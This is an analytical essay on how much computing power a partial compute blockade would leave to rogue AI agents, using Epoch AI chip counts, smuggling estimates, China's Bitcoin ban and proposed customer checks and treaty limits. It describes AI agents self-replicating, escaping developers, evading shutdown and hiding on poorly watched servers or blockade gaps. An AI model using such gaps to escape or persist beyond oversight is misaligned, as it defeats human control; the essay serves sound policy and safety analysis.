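# How much computing power a partial blockade leaves, and how much a rogue AI agent needs

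## What a partial blockade is, and the two sides of the argument

A compute blockade is a proposed defence against AI systems that no person or organisation controls. The companies and governments that hold the specialised chips used to run advanced AI would agree not to let those systems use them. Nobody has built such a blockade, and any real one would have gaps. Some chips would be in countries outside the agreement, some would be missing from every register, and some would belong to owners who do not know what is running on them. People disagree about how much these gaps matter. Some think that even a tiny amount of accessible computing power would keep a runaway system going more or less forever. Others think that a system with so little computing power would be too small to worry about much.

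### Chips, weights and rogue agents

The chips in question are accelerators, designed for the huge volumes of parallel arithmetic that AI needs. Nvidia's data-centre GPUs (graphics processing units) are the best known, and Google has its own, the TPU. Because accelerators differ in speed, analysts often count them in H100-equivalents (H100e). One H100e is the computing speed of one Nvidia H100, so a chip twice as fast counts as two.

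An AI model consists mainly of its weights, a very long list of numbers. Training repeatedly adjusts these numbers using large amounts of data. Running the finished model is called inference. Accelerators load the weights and compute an answer or the next step of a task. Some developers publish their weights, so anyone can download and run these open-weight models. Others keep the weights on their own servers.

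A model becomes an agent when someone runs it in software that lets it act. Given a goal, it can write and run programs, browse the web, send messages and work through many steps without a person intervening. A rogue agent is an AI system that no person or organisation controls. It might have copied itself out of the company that built it, or someone might have released it on purpose. In *The Closing Window*, a paper from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, Peter Barnett (2026) writes that such a system would need to be able to acquire computing power, copy its weights to new servers, and adapt to challenges such as attempts to shut it down. Researchers call these abilities autonomous replication and adaptation, or ARA.

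There is some evidence for this worry. In 2026 METR, an organisation that measures what AI models can do on their own, studied newly trained models at OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Anthropic. According to 80,000 Hours' *Landmark new METR report*, METR concluded that models at all four companies had the means, motive and opportunity to start "minimal rogue deployments" in pursuit of goals of their own, such as getting more compute. Those deployments would run inside the developer, on its own chips, whereas a blockade would matter most for an agent that had already left.

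The chips make a better target than the software because software is easy to copy. Barnett puts the weights of the leading open models at about one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive, and he says verifying that every copy of a model is gone is an unsolved problem. Chips are physical, expensive and hard to make. A few factories produce virtually all the high-end ones, and most of the world's supply, measured by performance, sits in relatively few large data centres. The other options are also much more drastic. Barnett points to a report from RAND, an American policy institute, that explores high-altitude electromagnetic pulses and a shutdown of global internet infrastructure as countermeasures, and he thinks even those might fail.

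### Coverage and what it leaves

Let S be the number of accelerators in some stated stock. Let c, the coverage, be the share of that stock that the blockade denies to rogue agents. The residual capacity is what the blockade misses:

R = (1 − c)S

If the stock S is one million accelerators (a round number, well below the real one) and coverage is 99%, R is 10,000. One agent may need eight accelerators, the number in a common type of server, so the chips outside the blockade could run 1,250 agents at once. Leaving fewer than n accelerators outside requires coverage above 1 − n/S, which is 99.9992% for eight chips out of a million.

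S must be defined carefully, because a government might reach 99% of data-centre accelerators but a far smaller share of all the chips that can run a model. Gaming cards, for example, can run some models. The coverage figure c must measure what the blockade actually denies, so a company that signs the agreement but fails to notice a rogue agent on its servers adds nothing to coverage while the agent stays there.

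R is also an upper limit on what rogue agents could have, and probably a generous one, because most uncovered accelerators already have owners and customers with uses for them, and an agent would have to gain access to them. R also doesn't measure how the chips are arranged, which matters because ten thousand accelerators in one building can do things that the same number scattered in ones and twos cannot.

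### The case that the leftover chips are ample

The simplest argument against relying on a blockade is that running a model takes far less computing power than training it. Barnett writes that a frontier model may take 10,000 or 100,000 GPUs to train, while a cluster of only a few GPUs can run it. His subject is wider than rogue agents. He asks whether governments could still restrain AI development in future if they decided to, and he describes a regime that would cap the computing power of training runs and move every cluster above a certain size into monitored data centres. Inference on existing models could continue, because he does not regard them as catastrophically dangerous. He advises never training a model that is, because governments would then have to watch even small clusters, which he thinks may prove prohibitively difficult.

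The table shows the formula's results for the same stock of one million accelerators, assuming eight accelerators per agent and the lower of Barnett's two training figures. The numbers illustrate the arithmetic and are not estimates.

| Coverage | Accelerators left | Agents they could run | Training clusters of 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 100,000 | 12,500 | 10 |
| 99% | 10,000 | 1,250 | 1 |
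| 99.9% | 1,000 | 125 | a tenth of one |
| 99.99% | 100 | 12 | a hundredth of one |

A 99% blockade leaves enough chips for more than a thousand agents but for only one training cluster, and only if someone could use all the uncovered chips on the same job. A blockade that fails completely to stop inference can therefore still come close to stopping frontier training. Barnett expects the barrier to training to weaken over time. Better methods of distributed training would let scattered clusters be used to train one model. Algorithmic progress also cuts the computing power needed for a given level of ability, by a factor of 3 to 60 a year on the estimates he cites. That range is too wide to show how long the barrier would last.

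A forum argument about a piece of fiction reaches a similar conclusion by considering what share of the world's chips one agent uses. *AI 2027*, a speculative story by Kokotajlo, Alexander and several co-authors, describes a fictional company, OpenBrain, that leads the field. In January 2027 its model Agent-2 becomes able to escape, survive and replicate by itself. *Most Questionable Details in 'AI 2027'* objects that Agent-2 seems to need so much computing power that only a few servers could hold it, and that their administrators would surely notice.

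A commenter replied with an estimate. In the story, OpenBrain has about 15% of the world's AI computing power, enough to run about a million copies of Agent-2, so one copy needs roughly one ten-millionth of the world's AI chips. The commenter did not know how many servers are that large but guessed "a lot", including academic clusters and at least a few hobby projects. Agent-2 could then use only the least secure 0.1% of them and might never be caught.

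These inputs come from a story, and the commenter was recalling them from memory, but the conclusion holds even if they are far off. If one copy needed a hundred times as much, or one hundred-thousandth of the world's chips, a residue of 1% could still run a thousand copies. The step from chips to servers is weaker. A copy needs its accelerators in one place, or at least well connected, and the least secure 0.1% of servers may well hold much less than 0.1% of the chips. The critic's point about administrators also still applies to any machine that somebody watches closely.

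### The case that scale is what counts

*We might be dropping the ball on Autonomous Replication and Adaptation* (Charbel-Raphaël Segerie, 2024) started a long exchange on LessWrong and its sister site, the AI Alignment Forum. Segerie argued that a capable enough rogue agent would be practically impossible to eradicate, because it could spread again from any one place where it survived. He did not expect the first such agents to kill everyone, and he thought their number would probably level off. But he feared that agents nobody could remove would then be selected for self-preservation and greater ability, and he put a 60% probability on a gradual, irreversible loss of control once they could adapt fully.

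Richard Ngo, an AI researcher, took the opposite view in the comments. He argued that rogue agents would operate on the fringes of society, constantly fending off attempts to find them and shut them down. To stay relevant, they would have to improve as fast as the leading laboratories with far less computing power. If they grew large enough to spend large sums, they would also have to deceive the police. Ngo granted that superintelligent systems could do all this, but he thought the threat from models near the human level was overrated. He compared that threat to North Korea's weapons programme in a world where the United States and China are racing towards something worse than nuclear weapons.

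Ngo added that the more work rogue agents do, the easier they are to detect. If he is right, the blockade's coverage, c, would rise as the agents' operation grew instead of staying constant, because a blockade that misses a single server might catch an operation of a thousand. The 1,250 agents in the earlier example could then never all run at once. But another participant suggested that rogue agents might end up with more computing power than the laboratories if they were good enough at breaking into machines, which implies that c would be low from the start.

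Hjalmar Wijk, a METR researcher who later co-led the 2026 study of rogue deployments, made the most careful statement in the exchange. He thought the world could shut rogue AIs out of most of the GPU supply, and that the AIs' position would worsen as the makers and sellers of newer chips took more care. He explicitly did not claim that they could get 5% or more of all GPUs or take over. But he thought rogue AIs of roughly human ability, in a world like that of 2024, "might be difficult to fully shut down" even if the world made a concerted effort.

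Wijk and Ngo both think that society could keep rogue agents small, and both doubt that small ones could compete with developers who have many more chips. Ngo objects to people who treat an agent's survival as a disaster in itself. He thinks a persistent nuisance that kills some people is very small compared with the benefits of AI. Segerie replied that he still thought the difficulty of stopping such agents was a fair reason to speak of a point of no return. More chip counts would not settle that part of the dispute, because it is about how bad a surviving agent would be rather than whether one would survive.

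### Four goals that need different amounts of compute

Much of the confusion comes from failing to distinguish four things a rogue agent might achieve: surviving, multiplying, improving itself, and rivalling legitimate developers. Each may require a different minimum amount of computing power, so a blockade can be strong enough to prevent one but far too weak to prevent another.

Of the things a rogue agent might do, surviving takes the least computing power. One running copy is enough, and a stored copy of the weights needs no accelerator, though it does nothing until somebody or something restarts it. The relevant quantity for survival is the absolute number of chips left over rather than the percentage blocked, even if that percentage is 99.

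For a population of agents to grow, new copies have to start up faster than defenders and chance failures remove old ones. The copies also have to earn enough to cover their costs or take what they need. In Segerie's simple version, if a GPU costs one dollar an hour and an agent can reliably earn more than that, the surplus pays for further copies and the growth is exponential for a while. The maximum population is the residual capacity, R, divided by the number of accelerators per agent, but a population could die out far below that maximum if removals outpaced new starts.

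The compute needed for self-improvement is harder to estimate. If it means training a stronger successor from scratch, Barnett's 10,000 to 100,000 GPUs give a rough idea. But Barnett also warns that models able to automate AI research could drive rapid algorithmic progress through inference alone, which would lower the requirement towards what it takes to run a large population of agents. Participants in the 2024 exchange raised the possibility that rogue agents could pick up improvements other people make, by using what the open-source community publishes or by stealing from the leading laboratories. In that case their own compute would hardly limit them.

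The percentage of chips covered is the right measure only if a rogue agent's goal is to compete with legitimate developers. If rogue agents had every uncovered chip and everyone else had the rest, the ratio between them would be (1 − c)/c, where c is the fraction of chips covered. At 99% coverage, rogue agents would have one chip for every 99 that others have. If the total stock grew from one million chips to one hundred million, that ratio would stay the same, but the number of eight-chip agents that the uncovered chips could run would rise from 1,250 to 125,000. People who cite the ratio and people who cite the number of agents can therefore both be right about the same blockade.

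The ratio assumes that the other side is using its chips to make progress. One participant in the exchange worried that governments might slow or pause AI development because it looked too dangerous, while rogue agents kept improving. Ngo answered that a world able to coordinate on a pause could just as easily throttle rogue agents. The participant agreed that this would reduce the risk, but thought cutting the agents off completely might be considerably harder than slowing the laboratories.

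## Counts of accelerators and what one percent of them amounts to

By the end of 2025, chip companies had sold about twenty times as much computing power as the earlier examples assumed, so a blockade with 99% coverage would miss roughly 200,000 H100e. At eight H100e per agent, that is enough for 25,000 agents. But a stranger could not rent most of those chips, and the count leaves out some machines that can run a model.

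### How Epoch AI counts the chips

The most detailed public estimates are in *AI Chip Sales*, by Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI. Chip companies do not consistently disclose how many chips they sell, so Epoch AI bases its estimates partly on revenue. For Nvidia, it starts with reported revenue, uses remarks on earnings calls to split that revenue among chip models, and converts the amounts into chip counts using estimates of each model's average price. Epoch AI's *AI chip production* gives the results by quarter. In the second quarter of 2024, for example, Nvidia sold an estimated 649,000 H100s and H200s, with a 90% interval of 552,000 to 762,000. Press reports and outside analysts fill some of the gaps for other companies.

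To add up different chips, the researchers compare their peak speeds at 8-bit arithmetic, a low-precision format now common in training and inference. Google's TPUv7, for example, is about 2.3 times as fast as an H100 by this measure. These speeds are theoretical, and real performance can differ.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) puts total sales by the end of 2025 at about 20 million H100e. Fewer were running, because a chip can wait weeks or months for installation. About 16 million were operating at the end of the year if the delay is three months, or about 12 million if it is six. The shorter delay fits a later figure in Epoch's *Largest AI Data Center* (June 2026), which compares the data centres Epoch had mapped with a world total of 20.2 million H100e on 31 March 2026, about the number sold by the end of 2025.

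Most of the 90% intervals in the sales database span a factor of about two, or 1.5 in either direction. If the same uncertainty applied to the whole stock, 1% of it would be between 130,000 and 300,000 H100e. The researchers are most confident about Nvidia and least confident about Amazon's Trainium chips. In April 2026 Epoch AI also corrected an error in its ownership data that had inflated the total by about a million H100e, or 5%. These uncertainties don't matter much for a blockade, because going from 99% to 99.9% coverage cuts what is left by a factor of ten, far more than any plausible error in the count would change it.

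### What enlisting the largest owners would leave

Five American hyperscalers (Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle) owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025, by Epoch AI's estimate, up from 63% in early 2024. Google had around 5 million H100e, a quarter of the total, mostly in its own TPUs, according to Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners Explorer* (2026). These shares are estimated less directly than the sales figures, because Nvidia says only that its five largest cloud customers bring in a little over half of its data-centre revenue. Epoch AI divides that revenue among them using analysts' estimates and the companies' capital spending.

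An agreement among five companies could therefore cover most of the world's accelerators, but it would leave out 29%, or about 5.8 million H100e, which could run 725,000 eight-chip agents. The next table shows how much of that remainder would be covered if the other large owners joined. It is calculated from Epoch's estimates, using the 20 million H100e sold as the total.

| Owners enlisted so far | Coverage | H100e left |
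|---|---|---|
| Five US hyperscalers | 71% | 5.8 million |
| and CoreWeave, the largest neocloud | 75% | 4.9 million |
| and xAI, now part of SpaceX | 78% | 4.4 million |
| and every company in China | 83% | 3.4 million |

Even if China took part, coverage would be only 83%. The other 3.4 million H100e belong to smaller cloud companies, national computing projects, firms such as Tesla, and whoever holds the chips smuggled into China. To reach 99%, the blockade would need to cover about 94% of what these owners hold, but Epoch AI has no full breakdown of who they are.

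The 71% is also the most that the hyperscalers' agreement could cover. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* counts a rented chip under the cloud company that owns it, even when a customer is using it. About half of Google's AI computing power goes to its cloud business, including the Gemini models it runs for other firms. If Google kept rogue agents out of its own projects but couldn't recognise one among its cloud customers, it would cover about 2.5 million H100e instead of 5 million.

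Missing one very large site would be enough to keep a blockade from reaching 99%. Epoch AI's *Largest data center compute* puts DayOne Nusajaya at about 280,000 H100e in January 2026, and Amazon's New Carlisle campus, which Anthropic uses, at about 690,000 in March. Either would exceed 1% of the world's operating capacity by itself. This concentration also makes much of the stock easy to find. By September 2026 Epoch AI's public map, *AI data centers*, covered an estimated 44% of the world's AI computing power at only 86 sites, but it did not show where the other 56% was.

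### All chips, rented chips and available chips

The number of accelerators that matters depends on how an agent gets its computing power. If it can run on any machine whose owner fails to notice, the whole stock matters. If it has to pay, only rentable capacity matters, and if it needs chips within a week, it can use only what a new customer can get in that time.

Epoch AI has not published a total for rented chips, but its estimates give rough limits. Its *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimates that at the end of 2025 OpenAI used 1.74 million H100e (90% interval 1.25 to 2.19 million) and Anthropic 1.19 million (0.84 to 1.72 million). Both companies own very little of the hardware they use, so these two customers alone were renting about 2.9 million. The upper limit is a little under 15 million, which is the 20 million minus the chips that were clearly for their owners'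 use: Meta's 2.3 million (Meta has no cloud division), half of Google's 5 million and xAI's 550,000. The true figure must be well below this, because Microsoft and Amazon also use some of their own chips, but Epoch does not know how many.

Neoclouds are easier to examine because their main business is renting out chips. Epoch AI uses CoreWeave's published power capacity to estimate that it had 781,000 H100e in operation at the end of 2025 (90% interval: 758,000 to 805,000). Estimates for the other neoclouds are much less certain. CoreWeave has cited an outside estimate that it is larger than the next 15 American and European neoclouds combined, which would put the total for all sixteen below about 1.6 million. But Epoch thinks neoclouds may own most of the quarter of Nvidia computing power sold that Epoch cannot assign to a named owner. Nvidia has sold more than 13 million H100e, so that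 would add at least 1.6 million to CoreWeave's total. Both could be true if many of the chips are in Asia or owned by very small firms. A range of one to four million H100e for all neoclouds seems reasonable.

Most rented chips are already promised to someone. OpenAI reportedly rents mainly on long-term contracts, according to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), so it keeps the chips for years. Epoch's estimates have no separate category for chips that a new customer could rent today, but its check on CoreWeave gives a hint. It assumed that customers paid for 80% of CoreWeave's capacity, at $2 an hour for an H100 or H200 and $3 for a newer B200 or B300, and got $4.93 billion of revenue for 2025, against an actual $5.1 billion. If a fifth of the fleet really was earning nothing at the end of the year, that would be about 156,000 H100e. This is weak evidence, because a higher price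 and a lower rate of use would give the same revenue, and an idle chip may be broken, newly installed or reserved. Listings on rental marketplaces would be a more direct measure.

The table below applies the same coverage to three stocks of accelerators. The first is everything sold by the end of 2025. The second, one million, is about the size of CoreWeave's fleet plus those of some smaller rivals. The third, 100,000, is only an order-of-magnitude guess at how many might be free at short notice.

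| Coverage | Left from 20 million H100e | Left from 1 million | Left from 100,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2,000,000 | 100,000 | 10,000 |
| 99% | 200,000 | 10,000 | 1,000 |
| 99.9% | 20,000 | 1,000 | 100 |
| 99.99% | 2,000 | 100 | 10 |

Even 99.99% coverage, the bottom row, does not threaten the agents' survival if they can use any accelerator in the world, because the accelerators left could run 250 eight-chip agents. It comes close to threatening their survival if they can only rent what is free this week, since what is left could then run just one.

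A blockade could cover 99% of all accelerators and none of the short-notice market, because the 200,000 H100e it missed could include all 100,000 H100e available at short notice. This may even be the more likely pattern, since the chips that are easiest to cover belong to a few giant companies, while many of those that a small new customer can rent belong to dozens of smaller firms. The 99% figure would then not show that the blockade had failed in the part of the market where a paying agent would look first. A government that cared mainly about paying agents could instead concentrate on companies that rent out chips, leave private fleets for later, and get more protection from a lower overall percentage.

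### How growth erodes a fixed percentage

The stock behind all these figures keeps growing. Epoch AI estimates that total capacity has grown about 3.3 times a year since 2022, with a 90% interval of 2.7 to 4.1 (*Global AI compute capacity doubles every seven months*, 2026). That average includes 2023, when the capacity that companies added each quarter was growing roughly sixfold a year. Since 2024 those additions have grown about 2.5 times a year, according to Epoch AI, which sees signs of a further slowdown, though they are not statistically significant. Its latest annual figure for growth in total capacity, in *Data Insights* of November 2026, is 2.6 times.

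If the stock multiplies by g each year, the uncovered share has to be divided by g each year to keep the residue the same:

1 − c after t years = (1 − c at the start) / gᵗ

If total computing power grows by a factor of 3.3 a year, coverage has to rise from 99% to about 99.7% after one year and 99.9% after two to keep the amount outside at 200,000 H100e. If computing power grows by a factor of 2.6 a year, the figures are 99.6% and 99.85%. If coverage stayed at 99%, the amount outside would grow in two years to 1.35 million H100e at the slower rate and 2.2 million at the faster one.

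To raise its coverage from 99% to 99.7%, the blockade has to capture the equivalent of every new chip. At 3.3 times growth, a stock of 20 million H100e becomes 66 million within a year. To keep the residue at 200,000, the blockade must take in all 46 million H100e of new capacity, except for what replaces uncovered chips that wear out or that it later brings in. Even a small leak from new production would add substantially to the residue. Broadcom, which supplies Google's TPUs, shipped about 2 million H100e of them in the third quarter of 2026, according to Epoch AI. If a tenth of those shipments went to owners outside the blockade, the original residue would double.

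The chips left outside a blockade may support more agents over time, even if the blockade's coverage stays at 99%. The same November analysis found that capacity for agentic inference, the computing that agents need, grew 4.6 times in a year while raw computing power grew 2.6 times. If the uncovered chips improved in line with the rest, coverage would have to rise from 99% to about 99.8% in a year and to 99.95% in two to hold the amount of agent work constant. That may be too pessimistic, because the uncovered chips could be older and slower to improve.

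### Why an agent would get less than the residue

By Epoch's median estimates, the five leading AI developers were using about 6.1 million H100e at the end of 2025, or 38% of the 16 million then operating. Companies inside the agreement would be using some of the chips outside it. Microsoft and Meta rent from neoclouds as well as owning fleets, and OpenAI rents from CoreWeave. If only the five hyperscalers had joined, part of the remaining 5.8 million H100e would be running their work. An agent that took those chips would displace a customer, who would be likely to complain.

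The market in 2026 shows how quickly spare capacity can disappear. Anthropic agreed to rent all of xAI's Colossus 1 data centre, about 300,000 H100e, and part of Colossus 2 for up to $15 billion a year. Colossus 1 alone has more computing power than a 99% blockade would have left in the entire world at the end of 2025. The price of a one-year H100 rental fell from about $3 an hour in 2023 to a little over $2 in 2024. Rental prices then rose by around 30% in 2026, which Epoch AI attributes mainly to demand from Anthropic and OpenAI.

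A blockade could also increase demand for the chips it doesn't cover. If the large cloud companies checked every customer, some lawful customers would fail the checks, and others would object to them or find them slow. These customers would move to sellers outside the agreement and bid for the same chips as any rogue agents. The sellers could then raise their prices or favor customers they already knew. The number who would move is unknown, but the covered market has millions of chips, so even a small fraction of its customers could use all the capacity outside it if only 10,000 chips remained there.

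High prices limit how many rogue agents can run much more than they limit whether any survive. At $2 an hour per H100, an agent using eight H100s costs about $140,000 a year, or $182,000 after a 30% price rise. An agent that did the work of a skilled professional might well earn that. Renting all 200,000 H100e left by a 99% blockade would cost $3.5 billion a year, more than two-thirds of CoreWeave's 2025 revenue. Ngo's argument that a large operation is easier to notice applies strongly here, since spending that much would make rogue agents one of the industry's biggest buyers. But a handful of agents could pay well over the market rate without noticeably affecting it.

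### Why the residue could also be too low

Epoch's sales count covers dedicated AI accelerators designed by Nvidia, Google, Amazon, AMD and Huawei. It leaves out gaming GPUs, ordinary desktop computers and other companies' AI chips, such as the hundreds of thousands of custom ones that Meta has deployed. It also misses older chips, because the data begin in 2022 for Nvidia and in 2024 for most of the other designers. This matters less than the other omissions, because the stock has grown so fast that older chips are a small part of it.

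The line between consumer and professional hardware isn't sharp, even among companies that rent out chips. CoreWeave had 17,000 GPUs at the end of 2022, and Epoch AI infers from their low power use that the fleet was mixed and included Nvidia's RTX cards, which are sold to gamers and designers as well as businesses. Epoch leaves this early fleet out of its estimate because its make-up is unclear and it would now be negligible compared with CoreWeave's newer chips. The fleet would still be significant next to the 100 or 1,000 accelerators in the lower rows of the table.

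Nvidia's accounts give a very rough idea of how many gaming cards there are. In the fiscal year that ended in January 2025, its data-centre revenue was $115.3 billion, according to Epoch AI, and data centres typically brought in about 88% of its revenue in 2024. That implies almost $16 billion from everything else, including gaming GPUs. If half of this came from gaming cards at $1,000 each, Nvidia sold about eight million of them in a year. Both the share and the price are guesses, so this shows only that the number is in the millions. Each card is much weaker than a data-centre chip, and most have too little memory to hold a large model on their own.

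If a large stock of hardware is left out of the count, a blockade's true coverage is lower than its coverage of counted accelerators. Suppose that consumer hardware amounted to 2 million H100e, a tenth of the counted stock, and that the blockade reached none of it. A blockade covering 99% of counted accelerators would then leave 2.2 million H100e in total, and its true coverage would be 90%. Tightening control of data centres from 99% to 99.9% would remove 180,000 H100e, only about 8% of what was left. The computing power available to an agent would depend mostly on whether it could use gaming cards, which are spread among millions of homes and offices.

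Counting in H100e can also understate the number of chips. Nvidia made the H20 for the Chinese market, with its arithmetic speed cut to satisfy American export rules, and it counts as only 0.15 H100e. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia sold 139,000 of them in the first quarter of 2024, which add just 21,000 H100e to the total. If a residue of 10,000 H100e consisted entirely of H20s, it would contain about 67,000 chips. That would be enough for 1,250 agents at eight H100e each if speed limits them, but for more than 8,000 at eight chips each if an agent can run on slow chips and mainly needs their memory.

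## How complete past embargoes were and what proposed limits would miss

The 99% in these tables is an assumption. Nobody has yet tried to keep accelerators from AI agents, so the nearest evidence comes from two bans aimed at people. The United States has restricted sales of advanced chips to China since October 2022, and China outlawed cryptocurrency mining in June 2021. Neither ban seems to have reached 99% for more than a few weeks. Proposals for tracking AI computing would also miss an agent running on eight chips, because they exempt small users by design.

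### Chips smuggled into China

The US Commerce Department tightened its chip export controls in October 2023 and extended them to Nvidia's slowed-down H20 in April 2025. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had still brought about 660,000 H100 equivalents (H100e) into China by the end of 2025 (90% interval: 290,000 to 1.6 million). The median is roughly a third of all the AI computing power in China and would be enough to run 82,500 agents at eight H100e each.

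The Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, made an earlier estimate in *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025). It put the number of chips smuggled in 2024 between 10,000 and several hundred thousand, with a median of about 140,000. Epoch AI's estimate for the same year is 169,000. The similarity of the two estimates is only limited evidence of their accuracy, because Epoch borrowed part of its model from CNAS and both extrapolate from known cases. Those cases add up to about 280,000 H100e, and prosecutors have yet to prove most of them in court.

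The median estimate of the leak, 660,000 H100e, is 3.3% of the world stock of 20 million, so by this measure the controls' coverage was about 97%. The ends of Epoch's interval give 92% and 98.5%. This measure overstates coverage, because the world stock includes chips that no smuggler could buy, such as the TPUs in Google's own data centers. The chips in the known cases are Nvidia's, and 660,000 is about 5% of the 13 million or more H100e that Nvidia has sold.

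Smuggling also grew with the supply. Epoch's median estimate of smuggled computing power rose from 159,000 H100e in 2024 to 480,000 in 2025. It tripled while additions to the world's capacity were growing about 2.5 times a year. Part of the increase came from the H20 restriction, which gave Chinese buyers a new reason to smuggle.

On the other hand, the United States spent little on enforcement. By CNAS's figures, smugglers probably made $140 million in profit from just three reported cases, while the agency responsible for the controls had $55 million a year to enforce them. Governments that believed a rogue AI was at large would presumably spend more, so 97% may be well short of what is possible.

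Past smuggling would still make a later blockade harder because, as Barnett points out, smuggled chips may lack the formal records that investigators would use to find them. If all 660,000 smuggled H100e stayed hidden, a blockade could cover at most 97% of the world stock, even if every other owner joined. China's government could probably find many of them if it wanted to, since selling the chips is legal there and dozens of dealers advertise them.

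The evidence on prices is thin. Epoch AI notes that smuggled chips may sell for 1.5 to 2 times the manufacturer's price. In the two deals for which it gives both prices, one dealer sold $50 million worth of hardware for $103 million, and another sold $180 million worth for $230 million, a premium of only 28%. CNAS cites a *Financial Times* article from September 2024 with the headline that Nvidia's AI chips were cheaper to rent in China than in the United States. Low rents could result from weak demand or plentiful smuggling, but would be hard to explain if chips were severely scarce. If an agent had to pay double, its eight H100s would cost about $280,000 a year instead of $140,000.

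### Chips rented abroad

Smuggling totals leave out the chips that Chinese companies use without importing them. *The Geopolitical Debates Over Controlling Cloud Compute* (Tan, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment article, describes this channel as largely unregulated. INF Tech, a Shanghai start-up, used about 2,300 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips in an Indonesian data centre. Tencent made a $1.2 billion deal with a Japanese cloud company for 15,000 B200s, or about 37,000 H100e at the conversion rate implied by Epoch's smuggling figures. Alibaba and ByteDance seem to have trained their most advanced models mainly on Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

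All of this was legal when Tan wrote in May 2026, and it would have been legal even if the data centres had been in the United States. The Commerce Department could attach conditions to chips exported to foreign data centres but had not used that power to restrict rentals. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that would treat remote access as an export, had passed the House of Representatives but was not yet law. Tan knows of at least eleven state-linked Chinese entities that sought restricted American technology through cloud services in other countries.

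Tan gives no total for rented chips, so we can't calculate how much they reduce the coverage of the controls, but counting them would lower it. The 97% figure describes who holds the chips, while a blockade of rogue agents would have to control who uses them. Tan also expects that if the United States blocked only rentals from foreign data centres, Chinese firms would consider renting from American ones instead. A blockade that included only some cloud companies would similarly encourage rogue agents to rent from the others.

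Tan reports an argument that the INF Tech case matters little, because 2,300 chips are enough to fine-tune a frontier model but orders of magnitude too few to train a new one. The same rental would be large for a group of rogue agents, because it could run 287 of them at eight chips each.

### China's ban on Bitcoin mining

Bitcoin miners run specialised computers that verify transactions and earn new coins. China was once home to most of them. It banned mining in June 2021, but Cambridge Judge Business School's *Bitcoin mining* (2022) reports that it re-emerged as a major mining hub after a sudden rise in covert operations. The table gives estimates by the university's Centre for Alternative Finance of China's share of the network's total computing power.

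| Date | China's share of Bitcoin mining |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | 75.5% |
| April 2021, two months before the ban | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | about zero |
| September 2021 | 22.3% |
| January 2022 | 21.1% |

Cambridge Judge Business School stressed that much of the decline came before the ban. If total mining worldwide was about the same in January 2022 as in April 2021, the ban removed 54% of the mining that remained in China. That is a poor result for a government acting on its own territory, where it controls the police and the power grid.

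The two months at zero are doubtful. The centre cannot see the machines directly, so it relies on mining pools, groups of miners who combine their computing power and share the proceeds, to report where their members connect from. Blockworks' *China Reemerges as Top Mining Hub a Year After Blanket Ban* names four such pools. A miner who connects through a server in another country can appear to be there. Cryptonewz's *China’s Global Bitcoin Hashrate Share Leaps up from Zero to Over 21%* quotes the centre's concession that its method was "theoretically vulnerable to deliberate obfuscation". The South China Morning Post's *China may have massive underground bitcoin mining operations despite ban last year* reports that the data suggest miners hid behind foreign proxies until they thought it was safe to stop.

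The American figures fit a different explanation, that Chinese machines had been switched off and later came back on. The US share was 35.4% at the end of August 2021, according to Michel Rauchs of the Cambridge centre, and 27.7% in September. That is almost exactly the fall to expect if Chinese machines restarted while mining everywhere else stayed the same. If the miners had only stopped disguising their location, the US share would have fallen this much only if many of them had been posing as Americans. Some Chinese miners may have hidden while others switched off and waited. Either way, anyone who relied on the map's August figures would have concluded that the ban had worked completely. The centre did not publish the September figures, which showed otherwise, until May 2022.

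Those enforcing a blockade could make the same mistake, since they would also have to estimate its coverage, partly from what customers and hosts report. The comparison with Bitcoin is weaker in other ways. Bitcoin machines cannot run AI models, and they can earn money almost anywhere with electricity and an ordinary internet connection. Their owners also wanted them to run, whereas most cloud companies would have no such interest in keeping a rogue agent going.

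### Customer checks that start at the frontier

Egan and Heim (2023), in *Oversight for Frontier AI through a Know-Your-Customer Scheme for Compute Providers*, propose that companies renting out AI computing power be required to identify their customers, as banks are. A provider would verify each customer's identity and owners, keep records, and report to the government any customer who matches a high-risk profile. They suggest that the duty begin at the amount of computation used to train models such as GPT-4, which would have covered only a handful of models at the time.

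GPT-4 cost an estimated $50 million to train. A tenant who spent $140,000 a year on eight H100s would take about 350 years to spend that much. Newer chips do more work per dollar, so the tenant would reach the threshold sooner, but not soon enough to matter.

In a footnote, Egan and Heim imagine a model that behaves like a computer worm and seeks out more computing power to copy itself. They say providers should make sure such customers are legitimate legal entities. But their scheme would apply that test only to customers near the threshold, and their paper does not cover computing power used for inference. They chose a high threshold because, they argue, a lower one would collect too much information to be useful and put a heavy burden on the industry.

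Tan's more recent suggestions also depend on size. He would apply strict checks to companies already on the US government's restricted list and audit other renters once they passed some level of computing power.

The banking model doesn't require such a high threshold. American banks identify all their customers and examine high-risk ones more closely. A cloud company could likewise ask every tenant of an eight-GPU server for proof of identity and reserve deeper investigation for frontier developers. Such a tenant spends $140,000 a year, so is unlikely to be a casual customer. Identity checks at that level would cover many more agents than the 2023 scheme, but they would add costs. Financial firms in the United States spent an estimated $40.7 billion on preventing financial crime in 2022. The rules may also do little at first if they aren't enforced. From 1972 to 1985, American regulators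 did not enforce the duty to report large cash transactions, and banks mostly ignored it until the Bank of Boston received a $500,000 penalty.

### A limit of sixteen chips

*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) has the lowest limit of any detailed proposal. It drafts the treaty on which Barnett, a colleague of theirs at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, based his plan for monitored data centres. Anyone could keep an unmonitored cluster with up to 16 H100e of computing speed and up to 1,280 gigabytes of accelerator memory, provided they did not combine it with others or use it for forbidden training. The memory limit closes part of the gap that slow chips such as the H20 would otherwise leave.

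The number 16 comes mainly from training calculations. The draft treaty would require approval for training runs above 10²² operations and prohibit those above 10²⁴. Sixteen H100s, running at half their theoretical speed in 8-bit arithmetic, would take about a week to reach the lower threshold and two years to reach the higher one. Small experiments would therefore stay legal, while a forbidden run on an unmonitored cluster would take impractically long. The limit also wouldn't affect most hobbyists, since 16 H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025 and very few individuals own that many.

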